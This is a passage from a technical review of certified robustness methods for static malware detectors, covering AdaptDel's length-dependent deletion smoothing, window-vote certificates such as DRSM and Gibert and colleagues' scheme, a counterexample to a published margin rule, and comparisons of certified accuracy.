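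Let $B_j(q)$ be the probability that exactly $j$ bytes of $z^\star$ survive at deletion rate $q$. One adds up the values $B_j(\psi)$, starting from the longest or the shortest remainders as the case requires, until the total reaches $W$. If $J$ is the set of lengths used, then, apart from rounding,

$$p_y(\bar x)\;\ge\;\frac{\bar\psi^{\,|\bar x|-|z^\star|}}{\psi^{\,|x|-|z^\star|}}\sum_{j\in J}B_j(\bar\psi).$$

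When the rates are equal, the sum is $W$ and the formula reduces to RS-Del's Theorem 5. The same happens when the attacker only substitutes bytes, because the length doesn't change. AdaptDel's radius therefore can't exceed the radius that the fixed-rate formula gives at rate $\psi(|x|)$.

### Checking every neighbour by its length

The bound holds for any rule for setting the rate, including one based on the file's contents. But each neighbouring file could then have its own rate, so a certificate would have to check each neighbour separately. These checks need no further votes, since they all use the same $\mu$, but an executable has far too many neighbours to check.

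If the rate depends only on length, so does the bound, once $\mu$ is known. All files that result from the same numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions share one bound. For 128 edits, that leaves only 8,385 combinations to check. The algorithm checks every combination for one edit, then for two, and so on. The certified radius is the last one at which no combination fails. (The printed pseudocode returns the first radius that fails, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

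The following table compares three rules for the two files from the start of this section. Both files have a confidence of 0.9, and a simple majority decides.

| Rule | 10,000-byte file: bytes kept | 10,000-byte file: radius | 2,000,000-byte file: bytes kept | 2,000,000-byte file: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 99.5% | 50 | 101 | 10,000 | 101 |
| Floor of 99.5%, $k=5{,}000$ | 50 | 101 | 5,000 | 204 |
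| No floor, $k=500$ | 500 | 9 | 500 | 2,043 |

AdaptDel's settings would give the second rule for a collection with an average file length of 1,000,000 bytes. This rule doubles the long file's radius and leaves the short file's unchanged. The third rule gives the base classifier ten times as much of the short file, but shrinks that file's radius to 9 bytes, because a lower deletion rate makes an edit more likely to survive.

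Substitutions are the attacker's best option in all these cases. Under the third rule, 2,043 substitutions in the long file reduce the guaranteed vote to just over 0.500, while 2,043 insertions reduce it to 0.538. If the rate had stayed the same, the insertions would have reduced it to 0.540, so the change in rate lowers the vote by only about 0.002.

The table uses a confidence of 0.9 throughout to isolate the effect of the rate. MalConv's confidence may be far below 0.9 when it receives only 500 of a file's 2,000,000 bytes.

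### The results on text

Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel on four text datasets and no executables. The datasets were IMDB, SpamAssassin, Yelp (reviews rated one to five stars) and LUN (unreliable news). The base classifier was again RoBERTa, and the main baseline was CERT-ED at a fixed rate of 90%. Each entry below gives clean accuracy and the mean certified radius in words.

| Dataset | Average length | CERT-ED at 90% | AdaptDel, floor of 90% | AdaptDel+ |
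|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 134 words | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 231 words | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 words | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 270 words | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

(The paper's own table prints the IMDB results under "SpamAssassin" and the SpamAssassin results under a second "Yelp" heading. Its other results show which is which.)

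AdaptDel raises the mean radius by 14–32% over CERT-ED and lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. On Yelp and IMDB, most of the gain comes from the longest quarter of the texts, as expected, since the rule doesn't change the deletion rate for texts of below-average length.

AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius on SpamAssassin and LUN. The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the number of different texts within the certified radius. Each additional word of radius multiplies that number by roughly a million to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to about five words of radius.

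Much of this improvement seems to come from deleting more words overall rather than from matching the rate to the length. *CERT-ED* also reports results at a fixed rate of 95%, which the AdaptDel comparison leaves out. On SpamAssassin, this rate gives a clean accuracy of 97.8% and a median certified region of about $10^{67}$ texts, against 96.9% and $10^{73}$ for AdaptDel+. On LUN, the figures are 96.1% and $10^{61}$, against 95.1% and $10^{67}$. AdaptDel+ keeps an advantage of about one word, but its accuracy is about a point lower. The comparison between CERT-ED and plain AdaptDel is fairer, because both delete at the same rate at the average length.

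Huang and colleagues also ran five published text attacks on samples of 200 texts. AdaptDel withstood them about as well as CERT-ED, so AdaptDel's larger certificates brought no clear benefit against these attacks.

### What would carry over to executables

The proof works for any sequence of symbols, so it applies unchanged to bytes. But Huang and colleagues used fixed rates in their malware experiments, so the rest of this section is inference from the formulas and the results on text.

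A variable deletion rate could help executables more than Yelp reviews, because executables vary far more in length. Most Yelp reviews have between 28 and 887 words, so the longest of these are about 30 times as long as the shortest. The two programs in the example differ by a factor of 200. But if a few very long programs pull up the average, AdaptDel's usual settings would leave most files at the floor rate. A developer would probably have to choose $k$ and the floor separately.

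It's less clear that long programs can lose a larger share of their bytes and still be classified correctly. In their slides, Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short headline that has one key phrase and a longer one that has three. But a program may be long because it includes images or standard libraries, while the malicious part stays the same size. If 20,000 bytes of a 2,000,000-byte file are malicious, about 100 of them survive at a deletion rate of 99.5%, but only about 5 survive when the rule keeps 500 bytes of the whole file. In that respect, malware may be closer to IMDB, where one word can decide the label.

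If the deletion rate depends on file length, the attacker can also change the rate by changing the length. Suppose the attacker appends 1,990,000 harmless bytes to a malicious program of 10,000 bytes. At a fixed rate of 99.5%, the original program contributes about 50 bytes to each remainder, as before. Under the rule that always keeps 500 bytes, its contribution falls from 500 bytes to 2.5. With the 99.5% floor and $k=5{,}000$, it falls from 50 to 25. An attack of this size is far outside every radius in the table, so it does not contradict any certificate, but a length-dependent rate could make it more effective.

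Padding can also make a certificate look better than it is. If both versions of the program have a confidence of 0.9, the 500-byte rule gives the original a radius of 9 bytes and the padded version a radius of 2,043. The larger radius covers only files close to the padded version. If the detector wrongly calls that version benign, the larger radius applies to the wrong verdict.

AdaptDel+ can also give weaker certificates near the boundaries between its bins. Suppose one bin keeps 10 words on average and the next keeps 15, and an input with a confidence of 0.9 is one insertion short of the next bin. After that insertion, the bound guarantees only about 40% of the vote, so with two labels the input has a certified radius of zero. A rule that changes smoothly with length, such as AdaptDel's, avoids these jumps between bins.

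The search for the radius would also need to be faster. Huang and colleagues estimate, as a loose upper limit, that its running time grows with the fourth power of the radius. On text, the search takes less than 5% of the total time. But a radius of 2,043 is about 200 times the typical radius on SpamAssassin, so the search could take over a billion times as much work. A practical version would need a proof that some combinations of edits, such as substitutions alone, are always the worst.

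Another option is to pad every input to the same length. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does this for text prompts, filling each one up to a common maximum with a padding symbol. Appending $d$ symbols then means replacing $d$ padding symbols, and the certificate depends on $d$ and not on the prompt's original length. For executables, padding would stop the attacker from influencing the rate by appending content. But inserting one byte near the front would again count as a change at almost every position, whereas edit distance counts it as a single edit.

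## How does a vote over separate windows limit a contiguous change?

Random deletion protects weakly against a long run of altered bytes because the bytes it keeps come from all over the file. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, about 92% of remainders contain at least one byte from any given run of 500, so the proof has to allow for a change in nearly every vote if an attacker overwrites that run. If the detector instead cuts a 2,000,000-byte file into 20 windows of 100,000 bytes and judges each one alone, the 500 bytes lie in one window, or in two if they cross a boundary, so at most 10% of the votes can change.

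Scattered edits can affect a window vote more than they affect deletion smoothing. Twenty altered bytes, one in each window, could change all 20 window votes, but only 9.5% of the remainders left after random deletion would contain any of them.

Levine and Feizi (2020) made the same observation about images in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. If an attacker controls a 3 by 3 square in an image of 8 by 8 pixels, four pixels chosen at random include an attacked one 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps the square 25% of the time. At a similar risk of overlap, a block or band can hold many more pixels than a random selection, which made the base classifier much more accurate. In a program, a window also keeps instructions and text strings whole, except at its two ends.

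### Two ways of cutting the file

DRSM, the method of Saha and colleagues, works on an input of fixed length:

1. Pad the file with zeros, or cut it, to 2 MB.
2. Divide the result into $n$ windows of equal length $w$.
3. Let the base classifier, a MalConv with its input shortened to $w$ bytes, label each window malicious or benign.
4. Return the label with more votes, and call the file malicious if the votes are tied.

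The published versions use 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 windows, so each window is between about 83,000 and 500,000 bytes long. *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described an early form of the method and reported results for 10,000-byte windows.

A fixed input length gives every file the same number of votes. But a 500,000-byte program fills only five of 20 windows, and the other 15 contain only zeros. The base classifier must give these identical windows the same label, so if they all vote, they outnumber the five windows that contain the program. Huang and colleagues list the fixed input length among their criticisms of the design.

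Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, divide the file itself into windows of $w$ bytes, so the number of windows depends on the file's length. A file of $L$ bytes has $\lceil L/w\rceil$ windows, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up, and the last window may be only partly full. In their 2024 paper, Gibert and colleagues test windows of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bytes. A 10,000-byte file has 20 windows of 512 bytes or three of 4,096 bytes, and a 1,000,000-byte file has 1,954 or 245. The majority again decides the vote, and ties again count as malware.

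These windows are much smaller than DRSM's. If MalConv keeps its usual 500-byte filters, each filter fits only one position in a 512-byte window, so the pooling step has only one value per filter. The base classifier receives no information about where in the file a window came from, and it is trained on the same rough labels as the models that Raff and colleagues trained on isolated pieces. However, the individual votes show an analyst which parts of a file look suspicious.

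The placement of the windows matters for a proof. In a related design, from *A Robust Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), each window covers a fixed percentage of the file, and the windows are placed either at random or in order, with possible overlaps. The paper tests this defence against attacks but derives no certificate. With 100 windows that each cover 5% of the file, neighbouring windows overlap by 80%, so one byte typically lies in five of them. The window length also depends on the file length. If an attacker appends 10,000 bytes to a 100,000-byte file, each window grows from 5,000 to 5,500 bytes, and nearly every boundary moves. Non-overlapping windows of a fixed number of bytes avoid both problems.

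### Counting every vote

Window ablation produces one reduced input per window, so the detector classifies all of them and counts the votes exactly, whereas RS-Del has to estimate its vote from a sample.

The certificate is therefore exact, with no error probability $\alpha$ and no loss from using a conservative confidence estimate. The deployed detector is also the same function as the one in the proof, so it always gives the same verdict for the same file.

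The original image method uses a band or block at every possible position, so its windows overlap heavily. For a 2,000,000-byte file and windows of 100,000 bytes, that would mean 2,000,000 windows, one per starting position, if windows may wrap around from the end of the file to the beginning. With windows of $w$ bytes, a run of $p$ altered bytes would touch $p+w-1$ of them. For 150,000 altered bytes, this is 12.5% of the votes, compared with 15% (three of 20) for separate windows. This small gain would require running the base classifier 100,000 times as often.

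Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier abstain on a block with no useful information, or vote for more than one label. In DRSM and Gibert and colleagues' scheme, each window casts exactly one vote. Abstention might suit windows that contain only padding, and the proof below would still hold.

### What each paper was first to do

All three groups describe their work as a first. Huang and colleagues posted an early version of the RS-Del paper, *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, on 31 January 2023. The early version of DRSM followed on 20 March. In the final DRSM paper, Saha and colleagues claim to be the first to offer certified robustness in static detection of malicious executables. The early version of RS-Del appeared seven weeks before that of DRSM, although Huang and colleagues call the two projects concurrent. The early DRSM paper claims more narrowly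 to be the first in the malware field to build a certified defence on byte-level ablation, which fits the record better.

The final RS-Del paper claims the first certified defence for sequence classifiers against an attacker with an edit-distance budget. In 2024, Gibert and colleagues claimed the first certified defence that can use any base network and covers attacks that keep the program working. RS-Del already had both properties within its certified radius. The 2024 paper added a certificate for payloads of many kilobytes inserted inside the file.

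Certified malware detection in a wider sense is older than these papers. Huang and colleagues cite work from 2020 that certified PDF malware detectors against the insertion and deletion of parts of a document.

### The rule for overwritten bytes

Suppose an attacker overwrites $p$ consecutive bytes and leaves the rest of the file in place. If the run starts at a window boundary, it touches $\lceil p/w\rceil$ windows. Starting anywhere else can add at most one more. The number of windows whose content changes is therefore at most

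$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{p}{w}\right\rceil+1.$$

This bound is slightly loose. The exact maximum is $\lceil (p-1)/w\rceil+1$, which is one lower than the bound when $p$ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by $w$. For example, a single altered byte touches one window, but the bound allows for two.

All other windows contain the same bytes as before, so the base classifier labels them as before. Let $n_m$ be the number of malicious votes, $n_b$ the number of benign votes, and $n_m-n_b$ the margin. When one window changes from malicious to benign, $n_m$ falls by one and $n_b$ rises by one, so the margin falls by two. If $x$ is the original file and $x'$ the altered one, then

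$$n_m(x')-n_b(x')\;\ge\;n_m(x)-n_b(x)-2\Delta.$$

A tie counts as malware, so the malicious verdict is safe whenever the right-hand side is at least zero:

$$n_m(x)\;\ge\;n_b(x)+2\Delta.$$

Ties count as malware, so certifying a benign verdict requires $n_b(x)>n_m(x)+2\Delta$. The early DRSM paper also used a strict inequality for malware. With an even number of windows, the margin is always even, so this required one more malicious vote than necessary.

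As with RS-Del, the proof works for any base classifier. It simply concedes the altered windows to the attacker.

### An example with 20 windows

Suppose a malicious file of 2,000,000 bytes is split into 20 windows of 100,000 bytes. Sixteen windows vote malicious and four vote benign, so the margin is 12 and $\Delta$ can be as high as 6. A run of 500,000 overwritten bytes touches at most six windows. In the worst case, all six switch from malicious to benign, and the file still counts as malware because the vote is tied at 10 to 10. A run of 600,000 bytes can touch seven windows and change the vote to 9 malicious and 11 benign.

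In general, the largest $\Delta$ is half the margin, rounded down, and the rule covers runs of up to $(\Delta-1)\,w$ bytes.

| Malicious votes | Benign votes | Largest Δ | Longest overwritten run covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 900,000 bytes |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 500,000 bytes |
| 13 | 7 | 3 | 200,000 bytes |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 100,000 bytes |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | none |

Even a unanimous vote can't protect a file against overwriting half of it, because the votes from the altered half could equal those from the rest, and the window at the boundary would then decide the result. A narrow majority of 11 to 9 gives no useful protection, since overwriting two bytes, one on each side of a window boundary, could change two votes.

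Shorter windows waste less of the file at the boundaries, which helps short files most. The next table applies the same rule to two files in the best possible case, where every window votes malicious.

| Window length | 10,000-byte file: windows | 10,000-byte file: longest run covered | 100,000-byte file: windows | 100,000-byte file: longest run covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 20 | 4,608 bytes | 196 | 49,664 bytes |
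| 1,024 bytes | 10 | 4,096 bytes | 98 | 49,152 bytes |
| 2,048 bytes | 5 | 2,048 bytes | 49 | 47,104 bytes |
| 4,096 bytes | 3 | none | 25 | 45,056 bytes |

With three windows, a patch across one boundary can change two of the three votes. So at a window length of 4,096 bytes, no file of 12,288 bytes or less can have a certificate for two or more overwritten bytes, however good the base classifier is. Shorter windows divide a file into more votes, but they also give the base classifier fewer bytes to work from, which makes it less accurate and reduces the vote margins.

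The rule uses only the vote totals, but the detector could certify a larger change by also using the position of each vote. Suppose the 20 votes repeat the pattern malicious, malicious, benign, which gives 14 malicious votes and six benign ones. The margin of 8 certifies 300,000 bytes. But any six consecutive windows in this pattern contain only four malicious votes, so an attacker who controls six windows can at most force a tie. Checking each possible position of the patch would therefore extend the certificate to 500,000 bytes with very little extra computation. Levine and Feizi note that other researchers later found a tighter certificate for their image method.

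### Several patches at once

If an attacker overwrites several separate runs of lengths $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the affected windows add up:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\left\lceil\frac{p_i}{w}\right\rceil+1\right).$$

Each extra patch can straddle another window boundary, so the certificate covers fewer bytes in total. The file with 16 malicious votes tolerates one patch of 500,000 bytes but only three patches of 100,000 bytes each.

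Window ablation fares worst against very small patches scattered across many windows. Altering one byte in each of seven windows classified as malicious could turn the vote from 16–4 to 9–11, so the window-ablation certificate does not cover such a change. The same file may tolerate half a million altered bytes in one place. RS-Del, with a confidence of 0.9 and a deletion rate of 99.5%, covers any 101 single-byte edits, wherever they are. Huang and colleagues object to the patch model more generally, saying that evasion research does not widely assume it and that many published attacks readily break it.

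The number of votes an attacker can change depends on where the edits fall as well as how many there are. Edits in the same window count only once, because the proof already assumes that any edit to a window can change its vote. DRSM's windows are long enough that the first one contains all the headers of an ordinary program, so changing 20 header fields affects only one vote. With 512-byte windows, the same edits may affect two or more.

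### Why inserted bytes are different

The argument so far holds only if every unaltered byte stays where it was. Inserting one byte near the start of a full 2,000,000-byte input shifts every byte after it, so the content of all 20 windows can change and the proof no longer limits how many votes can be lost.

Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who may add or modify bytes in one contiguous part of the file. Their inequality covers modifications but only some additions. For example, they treat an attack that lengthens the DOS header as fully within their threat model because the new bytes form one block. But that block pushes the rest of the program towards the end of the file. Unless the shift is a whole number of windows, every later window changes, so the certificate does not cover the attack.

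Appended bytes are the exception, since nothing comes after them. In DRSM, bytes appended to a short file replace zeros that the detector would otherwise have added. Appending is therefore the same as overwriting, so the rule with $2\Delta$ applies unchanged. The detector never reads anything appended beyond the 2 MB limit.

In Gibert and colleagues' scheme, appended bytes create new windows. A new window can add a benign vote but doesn't remove a malicious one, so it lowers the margin by one instead of two. The attacker therefore needs roughly twice as many new windows as overwritten ones to change the verdict, and the limit for a unanimous file rises from about half the file's length to about its full length.

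### Aligning sections with windows

In 2024, Gibert and colleagues added a preprocessing step to extend this advantage to content inserted inside the file. Before cutting the file, the detector pads the headers and each section with zeros until each fills a whole number of windows. It pads only its own copy, so the zeros don't affect the program.

Suppose a program has 1,024 bytes of headers, a .text section of 10,240 bytes and a .data section of 3,072 bytes. With windows of 4,096 bytes, the detector pads the headers to one window, .text to three and .data to one, for a total of five. If an attacker adds a section of 5,120 bytes between .text and .data, the new section is padded to two windows of its own, and the .data window keeps exactly the same content. Without the padding, the insertion would have shifted .data relative to the window boundaries.

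With 512-byte windows, many files need no padding because a file alignment of 512 bytes already lines up their sections with the windows. Longer windows depend on preprocessing.

Padding also changes the weight of each part in the vote. A 512-byte section gets a full vote, the same as a window with 4,096 bytes of code. An attacker can therefore gain more votes by adding many small sections instead of one large one. Ten 512-byte sections add ten votes, while a single 5,120-byte section adds two. The formula for several patches accounts for this because it counts each payload separately.

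### Counting votes after an insertion

For a payload of $p$ bytes, Gibert and colleagues use the same $\Delta=\lceil p/w\rceil+1$ as before but require only half the margin:

$$n_m(x)\;\ge\;n_b(x)+\Delta.$$

Their proof allows for $\lceil p/w\rceil$ new windows and for one existing window that the payload also enters. A direct count of the votes, which is not in the paper, shows that this margin can be one too small. Each new window lowers the margin by at most one. But the existing window can change from malicious to benign, which lowers it by two. The total loss can therefore reach

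$$\left\lceil\frac{p}{w}\right\rceil+2=\Delta+1.$$

A file with two windows is enough for a counterexample. The windows are 4,096 bytes long and the file is 6,144 bytes, so the second window is half full. Both windows vote malicious. The attacker appends 4,096 bytes, for which $\Delta=2$. The margin is also 2, so the theorem certifies the file. The first half of the appended bytes fills the second window, and the other half starts a third. If the base classifier labels both of these windows benign, the vote is one malicious to two benign, and the detector classifies the file as benign.

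Padding does not remove the problem. If a section ends in the middle of a window, the detector fills the rest of the window with zeros. An attacker who lengthens the section puts the payload where those zeros would have been, so it still alters one existing window before it creates new ones.

The error arises because the proof shows that each vote count changes by at most $\Delta$, then uses $\Delta$ as the limit for the change in the difference between them. In the case above, the malicious count falls by one while the benign count rises by two, so the difference changes by three. The theorem appears in this form in both the main text and the appendix of the 2024 paper. The appendix proof reuses the argument for overwritten bytes but replaces $2\Delta$ with $\Delta$. Requiring a margin of $\Delta+1$ would fix the rule for appended content.

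The certificate needs a further correction for content inserted inside the file, because the attacker also has to edit the headers. Adding a section requires a new entry in the section table and a higher section count. Lengthening a section changes its recorded size and the recorded positions of the sections after it. The proof does not count these edits, although each header window they touch can change its vote and lower the margin by two.

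Suppose the headers and .text section of the five-window program vote malicious and its .data section votes benign, a margin of 3. The new 5,120-byte section gives $\Delta=3$, so the theorem certifies the file. But the section adds two windows that may vote benign, and the edited header window may switch to benign too. The vote would then be 3 malicious to 4 benign.

A single formula covers all these cases. If the attacker alters $a$ existing windows and adds $b$ new ones, the margin falls by at most $2a+b$, so a malicious verdict is safe if

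$$n_m(x)-n_b(x)\;\ge\;2a+b.$$

In the table, $q$ stands for $\lceil p/w\rceil$ and $h$ for the number of header windows that the attacker has to edit.

| Change | Existing windows altered | New windows, at most | Margin that is always enough | Margin in the published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite $p$ bytes in place | $q+1$ | 0 | $2q+2$ | $2q+2$ |
| Append after a full last window | 0 | $q$ | $q$ | $q+1$ |
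| Append after a partly filled last window | 1 | $q$ | $q+2$ | $q+1$ |
| Add a new section, with padding | $h$ | $q$ | $q+2h$ | $q+1$ |
| Lengthen an existing section, with padding | $h+1$ | $q$ | $q+2h+2$ | $q+1$ |

If all the header edits fall in one window, the published margin is one too small for a new section and three too small for a longer one. This matters little for 1,000,000-byte files with 1,954 windows, because few of them will have a margin so close to the limit. For a short file with windows of 4,096 bytes, one or three votes can be most of the margin. The published certified accuracies for inserted content are therefore probably somewhat too high, mainly at the longer window lengths.

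Padding also makes the division into windows depend on header fields that the attacker controls. If a patch of a few bytes changes the recorded size of an early section, the detector may add its zeros in a different place and shift everything that follows. The patch should affect at most two windows under the rule for overwritten bytes, but after preprocessing it could affect most of the file. The rule holds without qualification when the detector cuts the raw file at fixed positions. With padding, it applies only to patches that leave the section boundaries in the headers unchanged, and patches that move them require a separate argument.

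## How many files do window votes certify, and what accuracy do they cost?

A window-ablation certificate depends on how far one label outnumbers the other, so it covers more files when the windows of real programs agree more strongly. Saha and colleagues found that DRSM, which uses long windows, certifies at most 54% of its test files. Gibert and colleagues used windows of a few hundred to a few thousand bytes and certified more than 90% of files against changes to a tenth of the file. Much of this gap comes from how the two papers measure the budget and from the lengths of the files.

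### DRSM with 4 to 24 windows

Saha and colleagues started from a MalConv that the security company Endgame had trained on EMBER, a collection of 800,000 files from 2017. They retrained it on VTFeed, a private collection of 278,000 files from 2020, and on PACE, which they assembled in August 2022. PACE has about 15,500 benign programs, roughly half from SourceForge and most of the rest from similar download sites, and as many malicious programs from the malware archive VirusShare. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and took the test files from PACE only. An undefended MalConv with the same training classified 98.61% of the test files correctly.

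The table gives DRSM's results on the test files. The last two columns come from applying the rule for Δ to the figures in the paper's appendix, counting 2 MB as 2,048 KB.

| Windows | Window length | Clean accuracy | Certified at Δ = 2 | Certified at 200 KB | Certified at 500 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.85% | 18.85% |
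| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.9% | 24.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% | 31.79% | 17.01% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% | 47.13% | 21.81% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.1% | 21.26% |

Clean accuracy falls by less than one point when the file is split into eight windows, but by more than eight points with 24 windows. Saha and colleagues explain that a shorter window is less likely to contain enough malicious content for a stable prediction.

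Certified accuracy at Δ = 2 rises with the number of windows because the required majority becomes a smaller share of the votes. A malicious file needs a margin of at least four votes, which means 14 to 10 with 24 windows, 6 to 2 with eight, and a unanimous vote with four. A benign file needs a margin of more than four because ties count as malware, so the four-window version cannot certify any benign file. If the test set is half malware, as PACE is, that version's 12.2% certified accuracy means it certifies about a quarter of the malicious files.

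The other versions reach the same limit at their largest budgets. When Δ is half the number of windows, a malware file is certified only if all its windows are classified as malware. That leaves 3.7% of the test files certified in the eight-window version and 2.03% in the 24-window version.

Δ = 2 is also the smallest useful budget, because two altered bytes can lie on either side of a window boundary. The 24-window version therefore guarantees the same 53.97% accuracy against a two-byte patch as against one of 85 KB. With eight windows, Δ = 2 covers patches of up to 256 KB, so the accuracies in the Δ = 2 column apply to attacks of very different sizes. Against patches of up to 200 KB, 20 windows do best, and eight do better than 12 or 16. At 500 KB, 12 windows do best.

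The main text of the paper claims certified accuracies of 37–64% for a 200 KB change, but the appendix doesn't support this. Its test-set figures for changes of that size range from 12.2% to 47.13%, and none of its test-set figures exceeds 54% for changes of any size.

Certified accuracy also drops more than clean accuracy from training files to test files. With eight windows, clean accuracy falls from 99.67% to 97.79%, while certified accuracy at Δ = 2 falls from 52.74% to 40.85%. The detector still classifies most test files correctly, but the window votes are more divided.

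### Windows that contain only padding

If windows containing only padding vote, they can outnumber the windows that hold a short program. The DRSM paper's vote formula includes every window, but the paper says in its limitations section that the model mostly classifies padding at random and that DRSM "does not take them into consideration". This most likely means that padding-only windows do not vote.

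The accuracy figures fit this reading. According to the README for Saha and colleagues' code, the training script trains a separate network for each window position. Identical windows must all get the same label only when a single network is shared, so here the labels for padding can differ between positions. Each network still assigns the same label to zeros every time. If padding voted, these fixed labels would often decide the verdict on short files, and a clean accuracy of 97.79% would be hard to explain unless very few of the test files were short.

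Leaving padding out of the vote protects clean accuracy but makes short files impossible to certify. A margin of four requires at least four windows with content, so malware must be longer than 1,536 KB to be certified with four windows, 768 KB with eight and 256 KB with 24. Benign files need a fifth window, which raises the minimum to 1,024 KB with eight windows and about 341 KB with 24. These lower minimums with more windows may explain much of the rise in certified accuracy from 12.2% to 53.97%, but the paper does not break down its results by file length.

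The guarantee for overwritten bytes holds whether or not windows of padding vote. If an attacker appends content to a window that previously had no vote, the new vote lowers the margin by at most one, and the rule already allows for a drop of two. Separate networks don't weaken this guarantee, since an unaltered window still goes to the same network. But they make inserted bytes harder to handle, because even a shift by exactly one window length sends the old content to different networks.

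Lee (2025), in the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers*, presents DRSM2, which makes better use of the base classifiers on short files. The thesis also adapts PatchCleanser, an image defence whose base classifier receives a large part of the input at once. Lee reports that both outperform DRSM. DRSM2 has higher clean and certified accuracy than the PatchCleanser version, but the latter can certify changes too large for DRSM2.

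### Short windows on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues tested their scheme on BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious files from 581 families and 77,142 benign files, dated August 2019 to September 2020. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, which left 37,742 malicious files (about two thirds) and 39,360 benign files (about half). They trained on the oldest files and tested on the newest.

An undefended MalConv classified 96.96% of the test files correctly. The next table gives results for the window vote with MalConv as the base classifier. The budget is a percentage of each file's length.

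| Window length | Clean accuracy | Patch of 1% | Patch of 10% | Patch of 40% | Insertion of 10% | Insertion of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 96.06% | 95.36% | 93.49% | 62.49% | 94.94% | 65.08% |
| 1,024 bytes | 92.90% | 91.55% | 89.64% | 52.86% | 91.65% | 56.24% |
| 2,048 bytes | 95.64% | 93.88% | 91.63% | 55.93% | 94.17% | 64.10% |
| 4,096 bytes | 96.23% | 91.96% | 89.77% | 49.06% | 93.50% | 58.11% |

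With 512-byte windows, the vote lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Clean accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with window length, and the poor result at 1,024 bytes may be due to an unlucky training run. The paper gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

Gibert and colleagues used two other networks as base classifiers: MalConvGCT, from the 2021 paper by Raff and colleagues, and AvastConv, which has four convolutional layers. The choice of network makes little difference, with certified accuracy for a 10% patch between 88.7% and 94.1% across all three networks and four window lengths. The row for MalConvGCT with 4,096-byte windows appears to contain a misprint, because it lists a clean accuracy of 93.26% but a certified accuracy of 95.10% for a 1% insertion, and certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same files.

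The same paper reports 98.09% accuracy for MalConv with random deletion, but at a stated deletion rate of 3%, where even a unanimous vote has a certified radius of zero. The figure therefore doesn't show how much accuracy MalConv would lose with a useful RS-Del certificate, or whether it would lose less than with a window vote.

### Why certified accuracy reaches zero

If a file has $N$ windows, the rule for an overwritten patch is equivalent to

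$$\frac{n_m}{N}\;\ge\;\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{N}.$$

For a long file with short windows, $\Delta/N$ is close to the share of the file that the patch covers. Certifying a file against a 10% patch therefore requires about 60% of the windows to vote malicious, and a 40% patch requires about 90%. The certified accuracy of 62.49% for 40% patches means that in about 62% of the test files, at least 90% of the windows get the correct label.

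At 50%, Δ is always more than half the number of windows, so the required share exceeds 100% and certified accuracy is zero for every base classifier and window length.

The published rule for inserted content requires a margin of Δ instead of 2Δ, so a payload should have about the same effect as a patch half its size. The results are consistent with this. With 512-byte windows, certified accuracy is 93.49% for a 10% patch and 93.68% for a 20% insertion, and 62.49% for a 40% patch and 65.08% for an 80% insertion. When the payload is as long as the file, Δ is one more than the number of windows, so certified accuracy is again zero.

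This last argument assumes that the detector cuts the file into windows without first padding its sections. Padding can add windows. The 14,336-byte program from the earlier example has four 4,096-byte windows without section padding and five with it. A payload of 14,336 bytes gives Δ = 5, so the published rule would certify a unanimous vote of five. If the evaluation had padded sections and measured the payload against the original file, some files should have passed at a payload of 100% of file size. All twelve detectors score exactly zero there, which suggests that the evaluation counted unpadded windows or measured the payload against the padded file. With unpadded windows, the insertion results would apply only to content at the end of the file.

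Short files account for most of the accuracy loss at small budgets. As shown earlier, 4,096-byte windows rule out useful certificates for malware of up to 12,288 bytes and benign files of up to 16,384 bytes. With 512-byte windows, these limits fall to 1,536 and 2,048 bytes. A 1% patch therefore lowers accuracy from its clean value by 4.3 points with the longest windows but only 0.7 points with the shortest.

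### Why the two papers' results are so far apart

With 512-byte windows, Gibert and colleagues report 93.49% certified accuracy against a 10% patch. DRSM with 20 windows has 47.13% certified accuracy at 200 KB, which is also about 10% of its input. However, Gibert and colleagues take 10% of the actual file, so the patch is 5,000 bytes for a 50,000-byte program and never more than about 100 KB. DRSM applies the same 200 KB budget to every file, including that program, which is a quarter of that size.

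Window length adds to the difference. The rule allows for one extra window at a boundary, which is one vote in 1,954 for a 1,000,000-byte file with 512-byte windows, but one in 24 at best in DRSM. The next table shows the longest overwritten run each method could certify if every window with content voted malicious and padding-only windows did not vote.

| Method | 100,000-byte file | 300,000-byte file | 1,000,000-byte file |
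|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM, 4 windows | none | none | none |
| DRSM, 8 windows | none | none | 262,000 bytes |
| DRSM, 24 windows | none | 87,000 bytes | 437,000 bytes |
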